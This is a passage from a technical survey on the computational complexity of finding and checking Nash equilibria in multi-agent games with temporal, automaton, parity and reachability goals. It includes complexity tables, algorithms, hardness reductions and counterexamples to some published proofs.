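where each $\psi_i$ and $\theta_i$ is a condition on a single step. If all the premises hold infinitely often, then all the conclusions must too. For example, a client may want files to arrive infinitely often, provided that the network is up infinitely often and the client sends infinitely many requests.

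Such a goal depends only on what happens infinitely often. In the running example, suppose Agent 0 now wants both variables on infinitely often, and Agent 1 wants $q$ on and $p$ off infinitely often. The set $\{1\}$ had no equilibrium before but now has one. Agent 0 keeps $p$ off, and Agent 1 keeps $q$ on unless Agent 0 switches $p$ on, in which case Agent 1 keeps $q$ off forever after. Agent 0 can still get one step with both variables on, but its goal now requires infinitely many.

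In their 2022 paper, Gutierrez and colleagues decide E-Nash for GR(1) goals with the same algorithm as for LTL goals, but compute the punishment regions faster by replacing the deterministic automaton with two counters. The first counter advances when $\psi_1$ holds, then when $\psi_2$ holds, and so on, and resets after $\psi_m$. The second does the same for the conclusions. The agent meets its goal if the second counter resets infinitely often or the first resets only finitely often. This is a parity condition with three priorities, and even the old algorithms solve parity games with three priorities in polynomial time.

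The counters multiply the number of states by $(m+1)(n+1)$. For five premises and five conclusions, this factor is 36, compared with billions for the repeated-block condition.

The cost of the last step, the search for a run, depends on the property that the designer asks about. With LTL goals and an LTL property, E-Nash is 2EXPTIME-complete even if the input lists the system's transitions in full. The paper gives four cheaper settings:

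- With GR(1) goals and an LTL property, E-Nash is PSPACE-complete.
- With GR(1) goals and a GR(1) property, it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents, and the time grows exponentially with that number.
- With mean-payoff goals and an LTL property, it is PSPACE-complete.
- With mean-payoff goals and a GR(1) property, it is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time.

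The PSPACE-hardness in the first setting comes from checking the LTL property, not from strategy. If every agent's goal always holds, every profile is an equilibrium, so E-Nash is just the problem of deciding whether some run of the system satisfies the LTL property.

The growth in the second setting is exponential because the search tracks the counters of all winners at once. Realizability has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Take a propositional formula with three literals per clause, and let one agent cycle through the clauses forever, picking one literal from each. For every variable $x$, add an agent with no choices, whose goal is that the first agent does not pick both $x$ and $\neg x$ infinitely often. This is a GR(1) goal with the conclusion "false". All agents can win together exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

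Under a mean-payoff goal, each state has a number for each agent, and the agent wants the highest possible long-run average. The algorithm guesses a threshold $z_i$ for each agent $i$ and deletes every joint action from which $i$ could deviate and secure more than $z_i$. It then looks for a run that gives every agent at least its threshold. If the run must also satisfy a GR(1) property, the algorithm uses a linear program with one variable per transition, which measures how often the run's final loop uses that transition. The published linear program does not require the transitions used to be connected, so it can accept two separate loops, each good for one agent, that no single run can combine. Guessing a connected set of transitions first fixes the proof, and the problem stays in NP.

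### Goals as conditions on states

An agent's goal can also be a condition on which states the run visits. For a set $T$ of states, a safety goal is never to visit $T$, a Büchi goal is to visit $T$ infinitely often, and a co-Büchi goal is to visit $T$ only finitely often. A parity goal assigns priorities to the states. A Muller goal colours the states and lists the sets of colours that may occur infinitely often.

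*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues, 2015) determines how hard it is to find equilibria for these goals when the input can require an agent to win, require it to lose, or allow either. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) asks instead for an equilibrium with at least $v$ winners (high social welfare), or for one where no run of the system has all the same winners and at least one more (Pareto optimality).

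| Goal | Two-player game | Equilibrium with chosen winners | At least $v$ winners | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | PTIME | PTIME | PTIME | PTIME |
| Co-Büchi | PTIME | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P$^{\text{NP}}$ |
| Safety | PTIME | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P$^{\text{NP}}$ |
| Parity | in UP ∩ coUP | P$^{\text{NP}}_\parallel$-complete | NP-hard, in P$^{\text{NP}}_\parallel$ | in P$^{\text{NP}}$ |
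| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Deterministic Büchi automaton | PTIME | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME | – | – |

The first two columns of results come from Bouyer and colleagues, and the last two come from Bhaduri. Bouyer and colleagues' bound for two-player parity games predates the faster algorithms described earlier. UP contains the NP problems in which every "yes" answer has exactly one short proof, and coUP is its counterpart for "no" answers. P$^{\text{NP}}$ allows a polynomial-time algorithm to consult a solver for NP problems, and P$^{\text{NP}}_\parallel$ requires the algorithm to submit all its questions in one batch. Both classes lie inside PSPACE. The bounds assume that the input lists the transitions in a full table. A later section covers goals of reaching a state and shorter encodings of the system.

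Most of these problems have low complexity because equilibrium runs can have short descriptions. Except for automaton goals, whether an agent wins depends only on which states the run visits and which it visits infinitely often. So if an equilibrium exists, there is one with the same winners whose run consists of a beginning and a repeating loop, each of at most $|V|^2$ steps. An algorithm can guess such a run and then check it for profitable deviations.

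Simultaneous moves don't make the problem harder in the Büchi, co-Büchi and safety cases. *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) reports the same bounds for turn-based games, where only one agent moves at each state. With safety goals, however, requiring subgame perfection raises the complexity from NP-complete to PSPACE-complete.

### Finding a deviator among suspects

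Bouyer and colleagues let strategies depend only on the states visited, so the other agents may not know who deviated. A two-player suspect game handles this. At each state, Eve proposes a joint action and Adam chooses the next state. If he chooses the state her joint action leads to, all current suspects remain. Otherwise, the only suspects who remain are those who could have caused the move by changing their own action. Eve wins if every designated loser who is never ruled out as a suspect misses its goal. A run comes from an equilibrium exactly if Eve can propose it and still win whenever Adam departs from it.

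The suspect game has polynomial size because the transition table limits the number of suspect sets, which could otherwise be exponential. Each of $s$ suspects must have had at least two actions at the state where the deviation occurred, so the table lists at least $2^s$ joint actions there.

A small example shows how the search for a run works with Büchi goals. From state $a$, Agent 0 can stay or move to $b$. From $b$, Agent 2 can move back to $a$ or on to $d$, where the run stays forever. Agent 0 wants the run to visit $a$ infinitely often, Agent 1 wants it to visit $b$ infinitely often, and Agent 2 wants it to visit $d$ infinitely often. Agent 1 has no choices.

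The algorithm starts with a largest set of states that a run can keep visiting, $\{a,b\}$. Agent 2 would lose there but could escape from $b$, so the algorithm deletes $b$ and tries $\{a\}$. Staying at $a$ is an equilibrium in which only Agent 0 wins. Deleting states only when necessary is safe for Büchi goals because visiting more states infinitely often never makes a winning agent lose. The algorithm therefore never has to choose between alternatives.

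Bhaduri's algorithm for at least $v$ winners tests only the winner sets of the complete components, here $\{0,1\}$ and $\{2\}$. No equilibrium has either of these winner sets, so for $v = 1$ the algorithm wrongly returns "no". Using the decomposition by Bouyer and colleagues instead gives the right answer and keeps the PTIME bound.

With co-Büchi goals, visiting more states infinitely often can only add losers, and the hard part is choosing who wins. If the input names every winner and loser, as in realizability, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. An algorithm can compute Eve's winning region for these losers and search it for a reachable component that avoids the winners' sets and intersects every loser's set.

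Parity goals are harder because the agents may have to punish two suspects at once. The hardness proof encodes the question of whether an even number of formulas in a list are satisfiable. To certify that a formula is unsatisfiable, the run passes through a state from which either of two agents could divert it into a side game, where a third agent can defeat both if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. If everyone could see who diverted the run, defeating that agent would be an ordinary parity game. If actions were visible and the input named all the winners, solving these parity games would be the hardest step, because finding one run that satisfies several parity conditions takes only polynomial time. The additional hardness therefore comes from deviations that the others cannot attribute and from the need to choose the winners.

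Two-player Muller games are already PSPACE-complete, so for Muller goals the additional agents make no difference to the complexity class.

### Pareto optimality

Bhaduri's hardness proofs for Pareto optimality, which reuse the games from the proofs for social welfare, do not work. For safety and co-Büchi goals, one agent controls every state of these games and always wins, so every profile is an equilibrium. Some winner set is always maximal, so a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists whether or not the encoded formula is satisfiable. For Muller goals the proof fails for a similar reason, but the lower bound follows from the proof by Bouyer and colleagues that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is PSPACE-hard, because any equilibrium of their game is Pareto-optimal.

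The upper bounds can be improved. Bhaduri's algorithms compare numbers of winners, but a winner set can be Pareto-optimal without being the largest, as $\{2\}$ is in the example above. For safety, co-Büchi and parity goals, one can instead check in polynomial time, for each loser, whether some run satisfies the goals of that agent and all the winners. Adding this check to the algorithms that guess a run puts the problem in NP for safety and co-Büchi goals and in P$^{\text{NP}}_\parallel$ for parity goals. These upper bounds are no higher than those for equilibria with chosen winners.

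### Many automata and one player in control

In the last row of the table, each agent's goal is a deterministic Büchi automaton that reads the states of the run. Solving the two-player game is in PTIME, while finding an equilibrium is PSPACE-hard. The hardness proof shows that this gap does not come from strategic interaction.

The proof starts from DFA intersection, as the proof for DFA goals did. Given DFAs $A_1, \dots, A_n$ over an alphabet $\Sigma$, it builds a game as follows:

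1. The states are the letters of $\Sigma$ and two new symbols, *init* and *final*. The run starts at *init*, so a run spells out a word.
2. Agent 0 chooses the next state at every step, from $\Sigma$ and *final*. Its goal holds on every run.
3. Each agent $j$ from 1 to $n$ has only one action. Its Büchi automaton accepts a run that consists of *init*, then a word that $A_j$ accepts, then *final* forever.

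The symbol *final* has the same role as the end marker in the earlier proof, so all agents can win if and only if some word belongs to all $n$ languages. In that case, agent 0 spells out that word and then repeats *final*.

As in that proof, the equilibrium condition excludes nothing, because Agent 0 always wins and the others cannot change anything. This leaves a planning problem in which a single agent has to satisfy $n$ goals with one run.

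Such a run may have to be very long. Let $\Sigma$ have one letter, and let five DFAs accept the words whose length is one less than a multiple of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, respectively. The DFAs have 28 states in total and the game has only three, but the shortest word that all five DFAs accept has 2,309 letters. The bound of $|V|^2$ steps fails here because the automata also count how often the run visits a state. As with DFA goals, the problem takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

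To prove that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is also hard, Bouyer and colleagues add an opening round for each agent $j$, in which $j$ and Agent 0 each pick one of two options. Whether the options match determines whether the run enters the game or a sink, so either agent can change the result by switching. Agent $j$ wins in the sink and Agent 0 loses, so no equilibrium ends there. An equilibrium that enters the game must satisfy $j$, who could otherwise force the run into the sink. Deviations now matter, but only to enforce the requirement that everybody win, as the pair of agents with $r$ and $s$ did in earlier proofs.

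The EXPTIME upper bound comes from writing out the product of the system and all the automata. If strategies can identify the deviator, polynomial memory is enough, for the same reasons as with DFA goals. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) proves a tight PSPACE bound for a broader class of multiplayer games, in which each agent has an automaton that determines which of two runs the agent prefers. The bound also holds if the equilibrium must satisfy an additional LTL formula.

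## Checking a given strategy profile

In verification, the input includes a strategy profile, with one transducer per agent, and the algorithm checks whether the profile is a $W$-equilibrium. This problem is PSPACE-complete for DFA, NFA, AFA, LDLf and LTL goals, whereas finding an equilibrium ranges from PSPACE-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete for the same goals.

### Following all the transducers

The 2022 algorithm of Rajasekaran and Vardi runs the transducers side by side. Agent $i$'s transducer has state set $S_i$. In state $s_i$ it outputs the action $\gamma_i(s_i)$, and when it reads a joint action $\alpha$ it moves to $\rho_i(s_i,\alpha)$. A joint state $s = \langle s_0, \dots, s_{k-1} \rangle$ lists the current state of every transducer. This determines the next joint action $\gamma(s)$, and $\rho(s,\alpha)$ is the joint state that follows if the agents play $\alpha$.

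Suppose the goals are given as DFAs. The algorithm checks the agents one at a time, tracking pairs $(q,s)$, where $q$ is the state of the agent's goal automaton and $s$ is a joint state.

For an agent $i$ in $W$, the pair changes by the rule

$$(q,s) \to \big(\delta_i(q,\gamma(s)),\ \rho(s,\gamma(s))\big).$$

Every pair has exactly one successor, so the algorithm only has to simulate the primary trace. The agent meets its goal if $q$ becomes accepting. If $q$ has not become accepting after $|Q_i| \cdot |S|$ steps, where $S$ is the set of joint states, some pair has occurred twice, so the agent will never meet its goal.

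For an agent $j$ outside $W$, the pair can change in several ways:

$$(q,s) \to \big(\delta_j(q,\beta),\ \rho(s,\beta)\big) \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ with } \beta[-j] = \gamma(s)[-j].$$

The other agents follow their transducers, and $j$ can take any action at each step. If some path leads to an accepting state, the profile is not a $W$-equilibrium. The primary trace, on which $j$ keeps to its prescribed actions, is one of the paths, so the same search also checks that $j$ misses its goal there.

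Rajasekaran and Vardi present the search as a safety game in which the coalition has only one move at each position. They then search the primary trace for positions from which $j$ can win. A single search from the starting pair gives the same answer, because $j$ can follow the primary trace to any such position.

### Two profiles from the running example

Suppose the profile is "always $p$, always $q$" and $W = \{0\}$. Agent 0's goal is met if some step has both $p$ and $q$ on, and Agent 1's goal is met if some step has $q$ on and $p$ off. Each transducer has one state, so there is a single joint state, and its output is 11.

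- Agent 0 is in $W$. Its goal automaton reads 11 at the first step and accepts.
- Agent 1 is not in $W$. Agent 0 keeps $p$ on, so Agent 1 can only choose between 11 and 10. Its goal automaton accepts only on 01, so the waiting state is the only one that the search reaches.

Both checks give the right result, and the answer is "yes".

Now let Agent 0 keep $p$ on until $q$ has been on once and keep $p$ off afterwards, while Agent 1 keeps $q$ off, and let $W = \emptyset$. Agent 0's transducer has two states, *before* and *after*. Agent 0 passes the check because, with $q$ always off, Agent 0 can only produce 10 and 00. For Agent 1, the search starts at (waiting, *before*). If Agent 1 switches $q$ on, the automaton reads 11 and the pair becomes (waiting, *after*). If Agent 1 then leaves $q$ on, the automaton reads 01 and accepts. The answer is therefore "no", and the path the search found is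 Agent 1's deviation.

### Searching without writing the graph down

The number of joint states is the product of the transducers' sizes, so ten agents with four-state transducers have $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ joint states. Storing one joint state takes only 20 bits, two for each transducer. A goal automaton with eight states adds three bits. The algorithm keeps one pair of joint state and automaton state in memory, guesses $j$'s next action, computes the next pair from the transducers' tables and overwrites the old one. It uses another 23 bits to count steps so that it can stop, since a path that visits no pair twice has at most $2^{23}$ pairs.

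In practice, a program would instead mark the pairs it has visited. This is much faster and here takes one bit for each of the $2^{23}$ pairs, or one megabyte. With forty agents instead of ten, there would be $2^{80}$ joint states, already too many for any computer to mark. The PSPACE bound limits only the memory, and the search may still take exponential time.

Checking the agents separately also keeps the graphs smaller. Suppose each of the ten agents has an NFA goal with $2^{10}$ states. Ten separate searches each run on at most $2^{10} \cdot 2^{20} = 2^{30}$ pairs, while a single search that tracked all ten goals would run on up to $2^{100} \cdot 2^{20} = 2^{120}$ combinations. Both methods use polynomial memory, so the complexity class does not reflect the difference. The goals can be checked separately here because the profile already fixes the run, but an algorithm that looks for an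 equilibrium cannot separate the winners' goals this way.

### Why the goal automata can stay nondeterministic

An algorithm that looks for an equilibrium must make the losers' goal automata deterministic, because the coalition could otherwise react to the automaton's guesses. In verification the coalition cannot do this, because its transducers are fixed by the input and read only the agents' actions. To refute the profile, the algorithm must find a deviation by $j$ and an accepting run of $j$'s automaton on the resulting word. Both choices are existential and no opponent moves between them, so a single search can make both by guessing $j$'s action and the automaton's next state at each step.

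The same search therefore works directly for NFA goals. For AFA goals, the algorithm uses the equivalent NFA, whose states are sets of AFA states, but does not have to construct it. To test whether a set $T$ may lead to a set $T'$ on a letter, the algorithm checks, for each state in $T$, that $T'$ satisfies the "and" and "or" conditions of that state's transition on the letter.

A 30-state AFA has an equivalent NFA with about $2^{30}$ states, and storing one of them takes about 30 bits. The equivalent DFA can have about $2^{2^{30}}$ states, and storing one of those takes over a billion bits. A polynomial-memory algorithm could not store the current state of such a DFA.

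This explanation suggests that the second exponential should return if something other than an opponent could contradict the automaton's guesses. Random transitions can do this, because a deviating agent cannot know in advance how they will turn out. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) indeed shows that checking a profile in systems with such transitions is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, unless all strategies are memoryless or of bounded size.

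### Formulas as goals

With LTL goals there is a particularly direct proof of the upper bound, which Gutierrez and colleagues used for iterated Boolean games. They translate the transducers themselves into LTL, so that checking a deviation becomes a question of satisfiability. Agent 0's two-state transducer from above, for example, needs one extra variable $m$, which is on when the transducer is in the state *after*:

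$$\neg m \ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big(\mathbf{X}m \leftrightarrow (m \vee q)\big)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(p \leftrightarrow \neg m).$$

Agent 1 has a successful deviation exactly when some run satisfies both this formula and the agent's goal $\mathbf{F}(q \wedge \neg p)$. Any run where $q$ is true at the first two steps satisfies both. The formula omits agent 1's transducer because a deviating agent no longer follows it. The combined formula is polynomial in the size of the input and LTL satisfiability is in PSPACE, so this check is in PSPACE.

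The search can also work on a Büchi automaton for the goal, but then it has to find a cycle. Suppose the agent controlling $p$ wants both variables on at the same time infinitely often, and the agent controlling $q$ wants both off at the same time infinitely often. If both variables alternate, with $p$ starting on and $q$ starting off, exactly one is on at every step, so neither agent meets its goal. The search for the agent controlling $p$ finds a two-step cycle in which $p$ stays on and $q$ is on at every second step, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

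For LDLf goals, Gutierrez and colleagues intersect automata on the fly. For each agent, they first test whether the run of the full profile meets the agent's goal. If it does not, they leave out that agent's transducer and test whether any remaining run meets the goal. If the system restricts the agents' moves, the automaton for the legal runs needs only one extra bit of memory per variable, because its state is the latest setting of the variables.

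### Two separate reasons for the hardness

The lower bounds come from two different constructions. When goals are formulas, one agent is enough, because checking the profile in the one-agent game from the first section amounts to deciding whether a formula is satisfiable. The same game works for LDLf goals, and for AFA goals because deciding whether an AFA accepts at least one word is PSPACE-complete.

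The single agent's transducer has one state, so the primary trace is trivial. More generally, an LTL goal is easy to check on the primary trace if the joint states are few enough to list, because the trace eventually repeats a short block and an algorithm can tabulate whether each subformula holds at each position. In the one-agent LTL game, the only hard part is therefore the search for a deviation.

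With DFA goals, the difficulty lies in the transducers, because small transducers can together produce a very long run. For example, a chain of agents can act as a binary counter. Each agent stores one digit and outputs a carry when its digit returns from 1 to 0. The first agent adds 1 to its digit at every step, and each later agent adds the carry from the agent before it. Three states per transducer are enough. With twenty agents, the last one outputs its first carry only after more than a million steps. A two-state DFA can express the goal "eventually the last agent outputs a carry", but a direct simulation has to run for all of those steps to find that the goal is satisfied.

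Rajasekaran and Vardi replace the counters with the tape of a Turing machine that uses $n$ cells. Agent $i$'s action is the current content of cell $i$, together with the machine's state if the head is there. The new content of a cell depends only on the old contents of the cell and its two neighbours, so a transducer that reads three agents' actions can compute it with one state for each possible content. The machine has a single accepting configuration, in which every cell contains a special symbol and the head is on the last cell. Each agent's goal is that its own cell first contains the correct initial symbol and later the correct final one.

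In this reduction $W$ contains every agent, so the algorithm never has to search for a deviation. The last agent's goal would be enough on its own, because its target symbol contains the accepting state and appears only if the machine accepts. Rajasekaran and Vardi compare this with ordinary model checking, where hardness also comes mainly from the number of states of a system with many components.

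The number of agents therefore matters for DFA and NFA goals but not for formulas:

| Goals | Finding an equilibrium, two agents | Checking a profile, two agents | Checking a profile, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | PTIME | PTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| NFA | EXPTIME-complete | PTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| AFA or formula | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The effect of fixing the strategies is clearest in the NFA row. With two agents, the search graph has polynomial size and the algorithm uses the NFA directly, so all the difficulty of finding an equilibrium disappears.

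Many agents and complicated goals together do not put the check in a higher complexity class than either does alone. If a state of the goal automaton takes $a$ bits to name and a joint state takes $b$ bits, the graph has up to $2^a \cdot 2^b = 2^{a+b}$ pairs, and storing one pair takes only $a + b$ bits. For example, a 30-state AFA goal and ten four-state transducers need $30 + 20 = 50$ bits. A doubly exponential graph would require one exponential inside the exponent of the other, as happens when an algorithm makes an automaton of exponential size deterministic.

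### The strategies are part of the input

Verification has low complexity, but guessing a profile and then checking it is not an efficient way to find equilibria, because the profile may be too long to write down. In the example of the system that must report whether a block has occurred before, blocks of five bits already require a transducer with over four billion states. The bound for verification is polynomial in the length of the input, which includes these states, so when equilibrium strategies are that large, the exponentials appear in the size of the input.

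How the input represents a transducer also matters, because a complete table, like that of a goal automaton, grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore allow partial tables in iterated Boolean games. A joint action that the table omits leads to a default state, in which the agent sets all its variables to false. Rajasekaran and Vardi use bounded-channel transducers, which read the actions of only some of the agents.

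The hardness proof for DFA goals depends on this compactness, for the same reason as the proof for finding an equilibrium. With complete tables, the search takes only quasi-polynomial time. The one-agent proof for formulas does not depend on compactness, since LTL satisfiability is PSPACE-hard even with a single variable.

### Agents with limited resources

*Rational Verification in Iterated Electric Boolean Games* (Oualhadj and Troquard, 2016) gives each agent a budget. Each setting of a variable adds a fixed amount to the budget or subtracts one from it. A profile is feasible if no agent's budget ever falls below zero, and an agent succeeds only if the profile is feasible and its goal holds.

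An agent can therefore deviate only if no account, its own or another agent's, goes below zero. Suppose that one agent controls $p$ and starts with an empty account, which rises by 1 at each step with $p$ off and falls by 1 at each step with $p$ on. It starts with $p$ off and then copies the value that $q$ had one step earlier. A second agent controls $q$ and wants it on forever, but keeps it off. If the second agent kept $q$ on instead, the first agent's account would go to 1, then 0, then −1, so this deviation is not feasible and the profile is an equilibrium. LTL cannot express the accounts, so the translation into a formula no longer works. Oualhadj and Troquard instead search a weighted graph for a path that the deviating agent can follow, and state that the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

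The PSPACE upper bound cannot hold for compactly written transducers, because the accounts are counters with no upper limit. Suppose the deviating agent chooses an instruction at each step, and every other agent is a three-state transducer that earns 1, pays 1 or does nothing, depending on the instruction. The deviating agent's goal is for the instructions to form a legal path through a program and reach a certain line. It can achieve this goal exactly if the program can reach that line without any counter falling below zero. Richard Lipton proved in 1976 that deciding this takes exponential memory, which is more than PSPACE allows by the space hierarchy theorem. The bound can therefore hold at most for complete tables, where the number of agents, and therefore of counters, is logarithmic in the length of the input. The same argument shows that verification with only one agent left to make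 choices stays in PSPACE only if the memory contents of the rest of the system can be written in polynomially many bits.

### Preferences given by automata

Goals that are either met or missed allow a simple check, since an agent that misses its goal gains from any run that meets it. With finer preferences, the algorithm has to compare each deviation with the primary trace. *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) describes such preferences with a deterministic parity automaton for each agent. The automaton reads two runs $x$ and $y$ in parallel, one state of each at a time, and accepts if the agent prefers $y$ to $x$. Such automata can express that an agent wants to reach a target as early as possible, or that it cares about a second goal only if two runs tie on the first. Preferences over long-run averages cannot in general be expressed this way.

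Their games are turn-based, so one agent chooses the next state at each step. They prove that checking a profile is PSPACE-complete. For each agent $i$, the algorithm searches for a pair of runs that satisfies three conditions:

1. $x$ is the primary trace.
2. $y$ is a run on which all agents other than $i$ follow their transducers.
3. Agent $i$'s automaton accepts the pair, so $i$ prefers $y$ to $x$.

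The algorithm must now follow two runs at once. With ten agents and four-state transducers, it needs 20 bits for the joint state on $x$ and 18 bits for the nine transducers that still matter on $y$. It also stores the current state of the game on each run and the state of the preference automaton. To decide whether the automaton accepts, the algorithm guesses a cycle and stores the highest priority on it, since acceptance in this paper depends on the highest recurring priority. The memory roughly doubles, which does not change the complexity class.

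Some of these games have no equilibrium even with a single agent. For example, an agent can stay at its starting state for as long as it likes before moving to a target. It prefers to arrive as late as possible, but never arriving is its worst outcome. The search finds a better run for any transducer in the input. If the transducer moves after three steps, moving after four is better, and if it never moves, moving at any time is better.

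The hardness proof again simulates a tape with one agent per cell, but that agent's transducer now stores the cell's content as its memory state. The current state of the game records the machine's state and head position. The agent whose cell is under the head chooses the next state of the game according to the machine's rules and updates its own memory. Another agent decides at the beginning whether to start the simulation or send the run to a sink. It prefers runs on which the machine accepts, but its transducer chooses the sink, so the profile is an equilibrium exactly if the machine does not accept.

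This proof does not need compact tables. A transducer in a turn-based game reads only the current state of the game, so its complete table has polynomial size however many agents there are. PSPACE-hardness with simple goals therefore does not depend on bounded-channel transducers. The proof also shows that the problem can be hard even when the deviation is trivial. The only agent with a reason to deviate makes a single choice, and the difficulty comes entirely from predicting what the others will do.

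Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin also study a problem in which the input contains a run, given as a beginning and a repeating block, instead of a profile. The question is whether any equilibrium produces that run. The algorithm has to determine whether the other agents could punish each deviation, which means solving a parity game for each agent. These games have polynomial size because the input contains the full run and the preference automata are already deterministic, so the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. By a reduction in the other direction, it is also at least as hard as solving a parity game. Since NP ∩ coNP lies inside PSPACE, deciding whether suitable punishments exist for a given run is probably easier than checking punishments that somebody has already chosen. Chosen punishments can be harder to check because short transducers can describe very long and complicated behaviour.

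A 2025 algorithm for finding an equilibrium takes time doubly exponential in the number of agents. It uses a game in which one prover builds the run, a challenger deviates from it, and a second prover responds to the deviation. The first prover must not see whether the challenger has deviated, because the run has to be the same for all deviations, and games with such hidden information are hard to solve. The PSPACE algorithm in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* replaces the provers with an alternating automaton of polynomial size that reads the run as its input, so the run cannot depend on the deviation. Finding an equilibrium with deterministic preference automata is therefore in PSPACE, the same class as checking one. The two problems are also in the same class with DFA goals.

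## Goals of reaching a state, with the system given as a table or as a circuit

In the settings so far, an algorithm had to reason about formulas, automata or infinite behaviour as well as about agents. In their 2026 paper, Rajasekaran and Vardi use simpler goals. Each agent $i$ has a set $G_i$ of states and meets its goal if the run visits one of them at least once. Such a reachability goal needs no automaton and takes little space to write down. The remaining complexity comes from the system and the agents' interaction in it, and depends on how the input describes the system.

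### One system, two descriptions

An explicit system lists its transition function in a table with one row for each pair of state and joint action, which makes $|V| \cdot |D|$ rows. With 100 states and 20 agents who have two actions each, the table has $100 \cdot 2^{20} = 104{,}857{,}600$ rows. Each additional agent at least doubles the number of rows.

A circuit-based system represents the same information with Boolean variables and circuits. A state is a setting of the system's variables, and an action is a setting of the agent's own action variables. A Boolean circuit takes the current state and all agents' actions and outputs the next state. Each goal is also given as a circuit, which outputs 1 on the states in $G_i$.

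In the running example, Agent 0 wants to reach 11 and Agent 1 wants to reach 01. These are reachability goals because the state of an iterated Boolean game is the latest joint action. Adding a starting state gives five states, and there are four joint actions, so the table has 20 rows. The circuit copies the two action bits into two state variables and sets a third variable to show that the game has started. With twenty agents who control one variable each, the table has more than a trillion rows, while the circuit copies twenty bits and sets one more.

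Strategies are transducers that read the states of the system but not the actions. In the explicit model, they are also given as tables. In the circuit-based model, a transducer's memory consists of variables, and circuits compute its updates and outputs.

An algorithm can unfold a circuit into a table by evaluating it on every input, which makes the description at most exponentially longer. The paper gives these bounds for the two descriptions, with the number of agents in each hardness proof:

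| | Table | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | PTIME-complete (2 agents) | EXPTIME-complete (2 agents) |
| Verification | in PSPACE, PSPACE-hard for turn-based systems ($n$ agents) | PSPACE-complete (1 agent) |

### Finding an equilibrium

For tables, the algorithm resembles the one for DFA goals. It solves a game for each loser and then searches for a run in the pruned system. The search tracks the current state and the set of winners who have not yet succeeded, which gives up to $|V| \cdot 2^k$ combinations for $k$ agents. This number is exponential in $k$, but the table has at least that many rows. Everything the algorithm builds is therefore polynomial in the input length, and realizability is in PTIME.

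The matching lower bound starts from reachability games on a graph, in which two players own positions and move a token along the edges, and Agent 0 tries to reach a set $R$. Deciding who wins is PTIME-complete. Rajasekaran and Vardi turn such a game into a system with two agents whose actions are names of positions. At each position the system follows the owner's choice and ignores the other agent's. If Agent 0 names a position that no edge leads to, the run enters a sink where Agent 0 can never succeed. If Agent 1 does, the run enters a sink that counts as a success for Agent 0. A graph with 50 positions becomes a system with 52 states and a table of $52^3 = 140{,}608$ rows.

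As in the proof for AFA goals, Agent 1's goal set is empty, so Agent 1 never has a reason to deviate. An equilibrium with $W = \emptyset$ exists if and only if Agent 1 has a strategy that keeps Agent 0 away from $R$. Only one agent's choice matters at each position, so the order of moves within a step makes no difference here.

For circuits, the algorithm unfolds the system and does the same. The search for a run alone would need only polynomial memory, but solving the exponentially large games takes exponential time, so realizability is in EXPTIME.

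The lower bound uses an alternating Turing machine with $n$ tape cells. A state of the system is a configuration of the machine, meaning its tape contents, head position and internal state. With 15 internal states and 4 tape symbols including the blank, each cell takes 6 bits, so a tape of 20 cells takes 120 variables. Agent 0 picks the machine's move in existential and deterministic states, and Agent 1 picks it in universal ones. The transition circuit only checks that the move is legal and updates at most two cells, so its size is polynomial. Agent 0's goal is to reach an accepting configuration, and Agent 1's goal set is again empty. The machine accepts if and only if there is no equilibrium with $W = \emptyset$.

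In the EXPTIME-hardness proof for NFA goals, one agent writes each configuration cell by cell and an automaton checks for errors. Here the circuit computes the next configuration, and the two agents only play the game.

### When nobody knows who deviated

The correctness proof for the algorithm lets the other agents switch to punishing $j$ as soon as $j$ deviates. But the paper defines strategies on sequences of states, and the states may not reveal who deviated. A system with three agents shows that the algorithm can then give a wrong answer:

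- From the start, the run moves to a sink $c$ if Agents 0 and 1 both play "stay", and to $x$ if either of them does not.
- At $x$, Agent 2 chooses between the sinks $a$ and $b$.
- Agent 0 wants to reach $a$, Agent 1 wants to reach $b$, and Agent 2's goal set is empty.

For $W = \emptyset$, the algorithm finds that the others can defeat Agent 0 from $x$ by going to $b$, and Agent 1 by going to $a$. It therefore accepts the run to $c$ and answers "yes". But Agent 2 sees the same history whichever agent deviated, so its strategy sends the run to only one of the two sinks. If that is $a$, Agent 0 gains by deviating, and if it is $b$, Agent 1 does, so there is no equilibrium in which all three lose.

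The PTIME bound is still correct, because the suspect game of Bouyer and colleagues can replace the separate games. This game tracks which agents could have caused a deviation. It has polynomial size when the input is a table, and it is a safety game when the agents have reachability goals. On the unfolded circuit the same method takes exponential time, so the EXPTIME bound also holds. The hardness proofs hold too, because only Agent 0 has a reason to deviate in them.

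### An earlier result of NP-completeness

In 2015 Bouyer and colleagues proved that, for reachability goals, deciding whether there is an equilibrium in which the chosen players win is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem seems to imply that P = NP.

Their algorithm guesses a run made up of a beginning and a loop, each at most $2|V|^2$ steps long. It then solves the suspect game for the losers on that run and checks that the run never leaves the region where the others can punish every deviation. Their hardness proof encodes a propositional formula with three literals per clause. One agent passes through the variables in order, visiting either $x$ or $\neg x$ for each variable $x$. Each clause has its own agent, whose goal is for the run to visit one of the clause's literals. All clause agents can succeed exactly if the formula is satisfiable.

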